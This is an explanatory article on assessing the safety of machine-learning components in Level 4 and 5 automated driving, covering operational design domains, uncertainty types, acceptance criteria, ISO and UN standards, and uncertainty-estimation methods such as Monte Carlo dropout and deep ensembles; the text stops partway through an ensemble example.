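# Measuring the safety of machine learning in Level 4 and 5 automated driving: uncertainty quantification and black-box testing

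## Levels 4 and 5 and the uncertainty that learned components bring

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, with no person steering, braking or watching the road. Several companies run taxis on such systems with nobody in the driver's seat. Much of the software is machine learning, in which engineers fit a large mathematical model to recorded examples instead of writing rules for recognising a cyclist or predicting where a van will go. The learned models are generally more accurate than the hand-written rules they replaced, but they also fail in ways that nobody can find by reading their code, so developers and outside assessors have to measure how safe the finished system is. They do this partly with uncertainty quantification, which estimates the probability that a model's output is wrong, and partly with black-box testing,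 in which a tester sets up a situation and records what the vehicle does, without using any knowledge of its internal workings.

### What Levels 4 and 5 mean

Most engineers and regulators describe these systems using terms from SAE International, an association that writes technical standards for vehicles. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, which differ in how the human and the system share the work. Part of that work is the "fallback", the response to a breakdown or to conditions that the system wasn't designed for.

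| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
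| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the driver must supervise the system all the time. At Level 3 the person may stop supervising but must still respond to a takeover request, and the system allows at least several seconds for this.

At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) performs all of the driving and the fallback, so a person in the car is a passenger who may be asleep. The fallback ends in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. In one SAE example, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. The stop can also be as basic as halting in the lane. Remote staff may advise a stuck vehicle, but the ADS still does the driving. A system that usually manages the fallback by itself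 but sometimes relies on a person is Level 3.

A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. An ODD can cover places, types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day, and all of its conditions have to hold at once. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The ODD makes an assessor's work much easier. If it excludes heavy fog, nobody has to show that the car drives well in heavy fog, only that the ADS detects the fog and stops safely. This is still difficult because weather and lane markings change during a trip, and the ADS itself has to determine when a change calls for a fallback. According to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*, some cars from Waymo, Alphabet's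 robotaxi company, have driven onto flooded roads in extreme weather.

A Level 5 system has no ODD. It must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, at any hour, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. SAE International excuses it from white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice, where it may pull over and wait. The limit is therefore a human driver's ability, and any list of roads and weather that a tester draws up will omit some combinations the system must handle. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* explains that developers who expand a Level 4 service can define the new conditions and test against relevant scenarios, whereas removing the boundaries dramatically increases what they must account for. Even inside an ODD, the number of possible situations is unlimited, because the ODD restricts the driving conditions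 but not what people do in them.

Today's driverless services are Level 4. By September 2026, Waymo's service had reached 14 cities with openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Motional, a joint venture of Hyundai Motor Group, has opened its own service to the public in Las Vegas. Adding cities or winter weather makes such a system more capable, but it stays at Level 4 as long as any operating limits remain.

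The manufacturer assigns a system's automation level to describe what it intended the system to do, not to measure safety. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a level, and that a system designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot handle. "Level 4" indicates who is responsible for the driving, but estimating how often the car will crash requires separate evidence.

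### Where the learned models sit

Engineers usually build an automated driving system (ADS) as a chain of modules called the driving stack. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software uses the data to detect objects, track their movement and find the free space between them. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the path into steering and braking. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) describes learned models as established in object detection, tracking and prediction, and increasingly common in planning. The engineering for sensing and for following a planned path is more settled.

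Suppose a pedestrian stands between two parked vans at dusk, with only her head and one shoulder visible. The camera image is dim, and the lidar returns few points from her. The perception model outputs a box labeled "pedestrian" with a score of 0.7. The prediction model assigns one probability to her waiting and another to her stepping out. The planner then chooses whether to slow down or drive on. An error in an early component affects the later ones. If the perception model outputs no box, the prediction model has no pedestrian whose movements it can estimate.

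Detecting visible objects correctly may not be enough to choose the right speed. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which perception finds similar free space ahead. In the first, a motorway has a queue in the right-hand lane, and the car may use the free space. In the second, lessons have just ended at a school beside the street, a school bus is waiting on the opposite side, and children may come out between parked vehicles. The right speed depends on facts that no single image contains, such as whether it is a school holiday, and Ullrich and colleagues think human drivers are still better at combining such facts.

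An assessor can check the modules of a modular stack separately, for example by comparing the perception module's list of objects with the objects that were there. A developer can also replace one module without showing again that the whole system is safe, provided each module meets its specification. These advantages are shrinking because, in newer designs, the car's own plan feeds back into the prediction of what others will do, and the prediction feeds back into the plan. Ullrich and colleagues point out that the loop as a whole can then produce bad behaviour even when every value passed between modules is permissible.

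The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single learned system that takes in sensor data and outputs a driving path or commands. It produces no intermediate list of objects to check unless the developers add one. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai goes driverless in Las Vegas*, robotaxi operators have recently begun to adopt end-to-end models, but many keep separate driving rules alongside them because no human is there to intervene.

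### Why engineers call a network a black box

The learned models are mostly neural networks, long sequences of simple mathematical operations whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. The developer can inspect every weight but won't find a rule among them, whereas a programmer can point to the line of conventional software that makes the car brake for a pedestrian. The network's score of 0.7 for the woman between the vans comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and no single weight stands for "pedestrian" or "dusk".

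*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) attributes the black-box character of machine learning models to their size and nonlinearity. The models have up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for a person to follow without some simplifying method. Nonlinearity lets them approximate almost any relation between input and output, but it also means that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) collects work on an extreme form of this, in which researchers make changes to an image that people don't notice but that cause the network to misclassify it.

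Since the weights are there to read, one might hope to prove mathematically that a network never does certain things. Wäschle and colleagues report that this kind of verification is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. Researchers have made progress for networks of a common type, but size and complexity usually still rule out a formal analysis. That leaves testing from outside as a large part of any assessment. (A black-box test need not involve a black box. A tester can run one on perfectly transparent software, simply by not using what is known about it.)

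### The model's uncertainty and the assessor's

People in this field use "uncertainty" for two different things. Predictive uncertainty is a model's estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong on the present input. The 0.7 for the woman between the vans is an example. Assessment uncertainty is what the assessor does not know about the system's true risk, given the evidence so far. For example, an assessor may be unable to say whether the car fails to slow for half-hidden pedestrians once in a thousand encounters or once in a million.

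Predictive uncertainty and assessment uncertainty can vary independently. If a perception model gives every pedestrian in the dusk scenes a score of 0.99 but the assessor has only twelve such scenes, predictive uncertainty is low and assessment uncertainty is high. The reverse is true if the model's scores at dusk stay around 0.5, the car slows down each time, and the assessor can use a hundred thousand recorded encounters to estimate quite precisely how rarely they lead to harm. A model's high confidence is therefore not evidence that the car is safe until someone has checked that the confidence matches the model's record.

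Predictive uncertainty has two components, aleatoric and epistemic. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Shafaei, Kugele and Osman, 2018), an early short paper, applied this distinction to driving safety. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. The picture of the woman is grainy and a van covers her legs, and more training images would not reveal them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training images contain hardly any people at dusk, or none in a long hooded raincoat, the model's output on her is unreliable in a way that suitable data could correct. The distinction matters because better sensors or a lower speed can address aleatoric uncertainty, whereas epistemic uncertainty requires more and better-chosen data.

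The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Gansch and Adee, two engineers at the car supplier Bosch, call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only for a given choice of model. Adding a thermal camera, for example, turns part of what was noise into information. Their account also applies to the assessor's uncertainty. Whether the car slows for a particular pedestrian may be a matter of chance, with a fixed probability, but the assessor's ignorance of that probability is epistemic and shrinks with each observation.

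Gansch and Adee describe another kind, ontological uncertainty, in which the model lacks something relevant without anyone knowing. Their example is an astronomer's model of two planets that works until an unsuspected third planet disturbs the orbits. On the road, the missing element might be a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the developers chose the object categories. They concede that the boundary with epistemic uncertainty is blurred, but the distinction matters in practice because developers can hardly build a model to flag what they never thought of. Gansch and Adee put more trust in monitoring the system in the field and, before deployment, in keeping the ODD narrow.

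### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty exists before anyone collects data. Conventional safety engineering looks for deviations from a specification, but nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like or how to behave near every one. Shafaei and colleagues write that the requirements for a learned component are implicit in its training data. One of their examples is overtaking, which many countries allow on one side only. There is no guarantee that a network trained on recorded driving has learned this rule or will always follow it.

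The data are always incomplete. Rare and dangerous situations tend to be underrepresented, partly because they seldom occur and partly because people are reluctant to stage them, yet mistakes in these situations do the most harm. Labeling also introduces errors. When a pedestrian is half hidden, one annotator may draw a box around the visible shoulder, another may draw it around where they think the whole body is, and a third may miss the pedestrian. The model learns from all three annotators, and if they also labeled the test images, the same kinds of mistakes distort the test score.

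On the road, sensors add uncertainty through measurement noise, limited resolution and a limited field of view. The surroundings may also differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. Shafaei and colleagues describe a system trained in a country with orderly traffic and deployed in one with chaotic traffic, and another trained on wide four-lane roads and then used on a narrow two-way road. Much more ordinary changes can also cause shift, such as the first snow of the year or a new model of delivery van.

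Other road users are a source of uncertainty that no dataset can fully capture, because their goals are hidden and they respond to the car. Whether the woman between the vans steps out may depend on whether the car has slowed. Ullrich and colleagues note that planners which predict how others will respond to the car's plan tend to drive more aggressively, because they assume others will give way, while planners that ignore these responses drive more passively. How often the car meets a pedestrian in its path therefore depends partly on how it drives.

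Shafaei and colleagues proposed surrounding the network with runtime monitors, which check the system while it drives. One would compare each input with the training data and switch the car into a fail-safe mode when the input is too far from that data. They described the designs but reported no experiments. Their fail-safe actions were slowing down, stopping, and handing control to the human driver. A driverless Level 4 car has no driver to take over, so only slowing down and stopping remain, and stopping is unsafe in some places.

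### Why a perfect test score does not establish safety

Developers normally judge a model on a test set of examples they kept out of training. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no errors on 10,000 test images. If its true error rate is p and the images are independent draws from one source, the chance of this result is (1 − p) to the power of 10,000. That chance is still 5% when p is about 0.0003, so at the usual 95% confidence the test rules out only error rates above 3 in 10,000. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at that error rate the detector would get about eleven of them wrong. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the software tracks objects over many frames.

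The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the road supplies the same mix of images as the test set, which distribution shift makes false. It averages over all cases, including rare ones that the test set barely covers. Perhaps five of the 10,000 images show a half-hidden person at dusk, and five correct answers are very little evidence that the model handles that case reliably. The score also doesn't weight errors by their consequences. Missing a pedestrian for one frame at eighty metres counts the same as missing her at eight metres, where the planner has no time to recover. Nolte and colleagues take up earlier researchers' point that safety is a property of the whole system, and that engineers still lack a good way to translate a model's performance figures into it.

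Wäschle and colleagues reached a similar view in a 2022 systematic literature review. They concluded that any statement about a learned system's performance is statistical. For example, even if a traffic sign recogniser has a recognition rate of 100% on its test set, nobody may assume that it works properly outside that set. They therefore considered it highly necessary to specify an upper bound on the uncertainty of such a system's decisions. They also found that established safety methods concentrated on Levels 1 to 3 and on known environments, so higher levels needed new methods.

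The review's diagnosis has held up well, but it gave little practical guidance. It pointed to existing surveys of uncertainty quantification and to fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth between 0 and 1) without showing how to obtain the bound. It also left open which uncertainty the bound should apply to. A bound on the model's error for one input would help determine when the car should slow down. Regulators could use a bound on the whole vehicle's crash rate when deciding whether to license it, but deriving that from the bound for one input would take much more work.

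Later authors have mostly tried to identify what the uncertainty consists of. Nolte and colleagues build on a scheme by Burton and Herd, in which uncertainty comes from the environment, the system's observations of it and the system itself, and together these make it uncertain whether a safety claim is true. They then ask how much of this uncertainty is specific to machine learning. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that machine learning breaks the traditional development process, in which disciplined engineering gives good grounds to expect a safe product and testing then confirms or refutes that expectation. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open world causes much of this break. The pedestrian example largely supports them, because with hand-written software the van would still hide her legs and her intentions would still be uncertain. But hand-written software would not depend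 on labels and training data in the same way, and an engineer could find out why it had failed.

According to the same paper, ISO/PAS 8800, a recent specification for AI in road vehicles, presupposes safety requirements for the whole vehicle but gives no method for connecting them to the requirements for the model. The paper also argues that the risk from the open world can be reduced but never eliminated, so a bound holds only as long as the developers' assumptions about that world hold. It therefore calls for monitoring to continue after release and accepts that, in severe cases, the operator may have to ground the fleet until the problem is solved.

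## Stating what "safe enough" means before testing

No test could refute the claim that "the car is safe". A testable claim, with invented figures, would be that version 8.2 of the software is involved in fewer than one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles, at 95% confidence, when driving with nobody at the wheel in one named city, at up to 40 mph and in any weather except snow. This claim specifies the operational design domain (ODD), the software version, the harm, the rate and the confidence, and changing any of them can change whether the software passes.

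The ODD is the hardest part to define. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that nobody can define one completely, because anything physically possible can happen on a road. Designers of a motorway system might forget about cyclists, for example, since cyclists aren't allowed there. The safety claim can still be useful if it defines the ODD by streets, speeds and weather and counts every serious crash under those conditions, foreseen or not. It is nearly worthless if the developer is allowed to discard a crash because the cyclist shouldn't have been there.

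The version matters because a retrained model may behave differently in situations that nobody rechecked. The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require the software version to be identifiable for every collision the vehicle records. Deaths are the most important harm to measure but are so rare that they provide little data, while minor scrapes are common but may have different causes. The claim must also specify whether all crashes count or only those the automated driving system (ADS) caused. 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, the test would wrongly pass the system at most one time in twenty.

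Developers should decide all of this before they see any results. If they choose which harm to measure afterwards, they can usually find one on which the system looks good.

### Four candidate criteria

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk that the system must be shown not to exceed. One candidate is the crash rate of the average human driver, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A stricter one is the rate of an attentive driver. A regulator can also set an absolute ceiling, or require that the system pose no unreasonable risk in any single situation. Suppose drivers in some city had the following serious crashes per 100 million miles:

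| Type of crash | Average driver | Attentive driver | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden pedestrian | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Everything else | 90 | 44 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 40 |

With a ceiling of 60, this ADS meets the first three criteria. It fails the fourth because it hits half-hidden pedestrians more often than even the average driver. If its total were 55, it would still beat the average driver and stay under the ceiling, but it would not beat the attentive driver. A ceiling can also conflict with the comparison to humans. In a quiet suburb where the average driver has 30 serious crashes, an ADS with 40 stays under the ceiling of 60 but makes the streets more dangerous.

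The disagreement between the criteria is partly moral. A criterion based on the overall total allows a system to injure more pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the vehicle, if it prevents enough crashes between cars. A separate criterion for each situation does not allow this, but the result depends on how finely the situations are divided. With narrow enough categories, almost any system will be worse than a human somewhere, and each category will have too few crashes to distinguish a real weakness from chance.

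The EU regulation combines several of these ideas. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The manufacturer must show that the ADS does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so the hypothetical ADS above would fail. A footnote suggests an indicative ceiling of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, and allows other measures if the manufacturer can justify them. The ceiling is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it also depends on how safely humans drive.

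Because the ceiling of 10⁻⁷ deaths is set per hour, it allows more deaths per mile at lower speeds. In city traffic averaging 15 mph, it allows about 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles, four times the 0.17 it allows at 60 mph. The footnote gives no confidence level. At 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to support the figure from road experience alone.

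Crash records do not sort drivers by how well they were paying attention, so an assessor has to model the attentive driver or describe what one would do. For some emergencies, the EU regulation specifies the required performance. At up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, it only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A vehicle could satisfy that rule and still seriously injure the woman between the vans, so passing the prescribed scenario cannot replace the comparison of risk.

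### From a crash rate to a rate of missed pedestrians

The perception team cannot tell from a criterion for the whole vehicle how good its model has to be. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to work this out, and Nolte and colleagues add that researchers are still working on the vehicle-level measures themselves. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the assumptions is difficult, and those in the example below are illustrative.

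| Quantity | Assumed value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated serious crashes | 1 per 10 million miles | All causes together |
| Share allotted to missed pedestrians | 10% | The rest covers wrong predictions, bad plans, hardware faults and so on |
| Exposure | 1 encounter per 100 miles | A pedestrian enters the car's path and it must brake or steer |
| Failure to compensate | 1 in 20 critical misses | Neither another sensor nor a cautious planner slows the car in time |
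| Serious injury | 1 in 5 uncompensated misses | Otherwise the pedestrian gets clear or has only minor injuries |

A "critical miss" is one that lasts too long for the car to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian becomes visible 40 metres ahead, which is 2.9 seconds away. The EU regulation's parameters for emergency braking give the time needed to avoid a collision:

time needed = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

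Here v is the closing speed, β is the maximum deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 50 km/h the answer is 1.41 seconds. The perception model can therefore miss the pedestrian for about 1.5 seconds, or 15 frames at ten frames a second, before the miss becomes critical.

The tolerated rate now follows in three steps:

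1. Ten percent of one crash per 10 million miles is one per 100 million miles.
2. In 100 million miles the car has a million encounters, so one encounter in a million may end in a serious crash of this kind.
3. One critical miss in 100 leads to such a crash (1/20 × 1/5), so the model may have one critical miss per 10,000 encounters.

This target is far easier to test than the crash rate. About 30,000 representative encounters without a critical miss would support it at 95% confidence, which the car would meet in 3 million miles. Showing the corresponding crash rate directly would take about 300 million miles without such a crash. The hundredfold reduction in miles comes entirely from the last two assumptions in the table, so those assumptions need their own evidence.

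The assumption about compensation is probably the weakest. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But a van can hide a pedestrian's legs from both sensors, and if half of the camera's misses are also lidar misses, the joint rate is one in 2,000. Suppose that at dusk the rest of the system fails to compensate for half of the critical misses instead of one in 20. The target then tightens to one critical miss in 100,000 encounters. If the company also extends the service to a nightlife district with ten times as many encounters per mile, the target becomes one in a million, even though the model and the tolerated crash rate have not changed.

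The time allowed for a miss also varies. If parked vans hide the woman until she is 20 metres away, the car reaches her in 1.44 seconds and needs 1.41 seconds to stop, so even one missed frame is too many. Developers can lower the car's speed beside parked vehicles, which is often easier than requiring a nearly perfect detector. The derivation works best when it produces a separate target and maximum speed for each kind of encounter.

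An end-to-end system may not produce a list of detected objects that the assessor could check for misses. The assessor can still set a target for behaviour, such as a limit on how often the car fails to slow in time for a pedestrian, but it is then harder to measure perception separately from planning.

### Why per-frame accuracy is the wrong unit

Developers often report the share of camera frames in which a model detects pedestrians correctly, but this share doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated in a few encounters. Suppose the target is at most one critical miss per 10,000 encounters, and a miss is critical when the detector fails in all 15 frames available to it. A detector with 95% accuracy whose misses are scattered at random easily meets the target, because the probability of 15 misses in a row is 0.05¹⁵, which is effectively zero. A detector with 99.9% accuracy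 has ten times the tolerated rate of critical misses if its misses all come from one encounter in every 1,000, in which it never detects the pedestrian.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes a miss in one frame, such as an unusual raincoat, is likely to cause another in the next. Per-frame scores also give too much weight to easy cases. A car waiting at a crossing can record hundreds of frames of the same pedestrian in good light, while a person who steps out from behind a van may appear in only a dozen before the car reaches her.

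An encounter with a pedestrian is a better unit of measurement than a single frame. For each encounter, the tester records when the pedestrian first became visible, when the system first produced a detection it could act on, and whether enough time remained to brake. Per-frame scores are still useful for debugging a model.

### What the standards require of learned components

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers grade each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could control it, and the highest grade brings the strictest development rules. The standard includes numerical targets for random hardware faults, the strictest being fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. It sets no failure rate for software faults, which it treats as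 mistakes that disciplined engineering should prevent. This approach fits learned models poorly, because a network can miss the woman between the vans while every chip and line of code works as designed. ISO 26262 barely addresses that kind of error or the network's predictive uncertainty. It also doesn't provide a numerical risk limit for the whole vehicle, because it defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral concepts.

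ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, including harm caused by missed detections, glare and foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios into four classes by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car reliably slows for a pedestrian in daylight | Tests show that it brakes too late for half-hidden pedestrians at dusk |
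| Unknown | It would handle a parade float correctly, but nobody has tested one | It fails to recognise a person carrying a large mirror, and nobody has thought of the case |

The developers' task is to shrink both unsafe classes. For known unsafe scenarios, they can improve the model, lower the speed or narrow the ODD, and then test again. For unknown ones, they have to search for them using varied simulation and road driving, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Marko and colleagues point out that the unknown classes never become empty, because nobody can test every situation inside an ODD. The number of scenarios in each class is not very informative, because one unsafe scenario that occurs every week matters more than a thousand that may never occur. Under ISO 21448, developers therefore set an acceptance criterion and derive validation targets from it, such as a distance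 to drive without a certain failure. The standard includes some guidance on machine learning but no universal limit on a model's error.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with learned models most directly. It defines an AI model as one that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge", which covers neural networks but excludes software that only follows fixed rules. Developers must specify safety requirements for the model, show that the training and test data suit the ODD, examine properties such as robustness, and monitor performance after release. Models that keep learning on the road may need to meet further requirements. Predictive uncertainty can be part of the evidence.

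UL 4600, a standard from the United States for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. For machine learning, the developer must address issues such as gaps in the training data, unusual inputs and changes in the environment and, once the product is in service, track indicators that could prove the argument wrong. UL 4600 therefore addresses uncertainty in the safety assessment more explicitly than ISO 26262 does. It sets no maximum acceptable risk, so two companies can follow it while aiming for different crash rates.

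### What regulators require in late 2026

The United Nations has a common framework for driverless vehicles, but it is not yet in force. A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. There are two versions, each under a treaty with different members. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, according to the United Nations' official notice (2026), dated 30 July. The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, does not provide for mutual recognition, and each country has to bring it into its own law. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second treaty, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

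Both versions require the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must support this with a safety case and an audited safety management system instead of a fixed set of tests, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and monitoring continues after release. Manufacturers have considerable freedom in defining the competent and careful driver. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows comparisons with a reference driver, descriptions of good behaviour, or a combination, without presuming that any of these is better. This flexibility is reasonable for such varied vehicles, but it means two approvals under the same regulation may represent different levels of risk.

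The assessor also chooses tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal under which the test scenarios depend on the ODD and the safety case, and may be run in simulation. Some details remain unsettled. In documents GlobalAutoRegs lists for an October meeting, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end models need separate requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect and their failures are hard to reproduce.

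The EU's 2022 regulation already provides an approval route for vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. The manufacturer must document its acceptance criteria, its choice of scenarios, its validation results and the uncertainty of those results. If the system uses continuous learning, the manufacturer must also explain how data are processed. The authority checks the argument and has the vehicle tested on a track and in real traffic. Simulation can supplement the prescribed physical tests but not replace them.

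The EU's special scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step toward lifting that limit, starting with valet parking. Parking systems may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path. This requirement is much stricter than the rule for a hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street, but the low speed makes it more realistic.

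The United States has no equivalent federal approval for driverless systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, and some states, including California, require separate permits. In January the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sought comments on the UN draft. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may decline to incorporate such a regulation if it gives written notice of the reason. In July NHTSA began revising its voluntary guidance. The revised version may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and the comment period runs until July 2027. Until the government adopts binding rules, a company can put a driverless car on the road without showing a federal assessor that it meets a particular crash rate.

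In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that require authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself contains no numerical crash rate. In June 2025 the government announced that it would implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

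China has relied on national pilot programmes and local permits while it prepares mandatory standards. After the UN vote, its industry ministry said it was speeding up work on standards for Levels 3 and 4, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай участва в разработването на първия глобален технически регламент*. These standards will be based on the global regulation but have more detailed technical requirements. The added detail could matter a good deal to developers, because under the global regulation each manufacturer chooses its own measure of a careful driver.

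## Calculating the uncertainty of a perception or prediction model

A target such as one critical miss per 10,000 encounters is an average over many pedestrians, so it doesn't help the car decide whether to slow down for a particular one. The software needs a measure of predictive uncertainty for each output, which it must calculate within a tenth of a second if it processes ten frames a second. Some methods capture mainly aleatoric uncertainty and others mainly epistemic uncertainty, and an assessor without access to the model's internals can use only a few of them.

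### Softmax confidence

The cheapest measure is one that most classifiers already produce. The last layer of the network computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the half-hidden woman, raw scores of 2.2 for "pedestrian", 1.0 for "pole" and 0.1 for "background" give probabilities of 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. Many object detectors instead convert each score separately, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so their probabilities need not add up to 1. Engineers often summarise a list of probabilities by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally.

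Softmax confidence captures mainly aleatoric uncertainty, because training teaches the network to spread probability over classes that look alike in the data. It handles unfamiliar objects badly because the known classes share all the probability. A deer has to be classified as one of them even if the training data contained no animals. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, using lidar detectors trained only on scenes without certain kinds of object. When the threshold on the largest softmax probability was set to accept 95% of known objects as known, it also accepted about 45% of the unknown objects.

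### Predicted variance

Box edges and future positions are numbers, so there are no classes to share the probability. Instead, the network can output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, trace this approach to a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend. The developer assumes that errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and trains the network to minimise

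loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where y is the true value. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 1 metre. The loss is 10.9 if the network reported a σ of 0.2 metres, 0.5 if it reported 1 metre, and 1.6 if it reported 5 metres. Overconfidence is the most expensive mistake, but excessive vagueness also raises the loss, so training moves σ towards the typical error on similar inputs. Nobody has to label the uncertainty by hand. In the car, the method adds a few outputs to a single run of the network.

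Predicted variance measures aleatoric uncertainty. It tends to rise when an object is distant or partly hidden, or when the image is poor. However, the formula does not guarantee a large σ for an input unlike anything in the training data.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Epistemic uncertainty depends on how much the output would change if the network had learned something different from the same data. The ideal calculation averages over every possible setting θ of the weights, giving more influence to settings that the training data D make more probable:

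p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Henne, Gansloser and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that this approach is intractable for a network with so many weights. Engineers therefore approximate it with a limited number of samples.

Monte Carlo dropout samples several predictions from one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on when the network is in use. The network then processes the same image perhaps ten times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates epistemic uncertainty.

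Monte Carlo dropout is easy to add to a network that already has dropout, but ten runs take about ten times as long as one unless the computer can do them in parallel. Its samples are also all variations on a single network. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), the method has been shown to underestimate epistemic uncertainty in practice, and researchers now generally regard ensembles as better.

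### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that the developer trains separately on the same data, starting from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed using them to estimate uncertainty in 2017. The networks usually give similar outputs for inputs that resemble many training examples, but their outputs can differ widely where examples are scarce, because the data constrain them less. An ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times the training, memory and computing of a single network.

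For a classifier, entropy divides the total uncertainty into two parts. If K members give probabilities p₁ to p_K, and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ) + disagreement

The first term on the right is the members' own average uncertainty, which estimates the aleatoric part. The disagreement estimates the epistemic part. Here are two ensembles of five, both asked whether the object between the vans is a pedestrian:

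| Members' probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Members' own average (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

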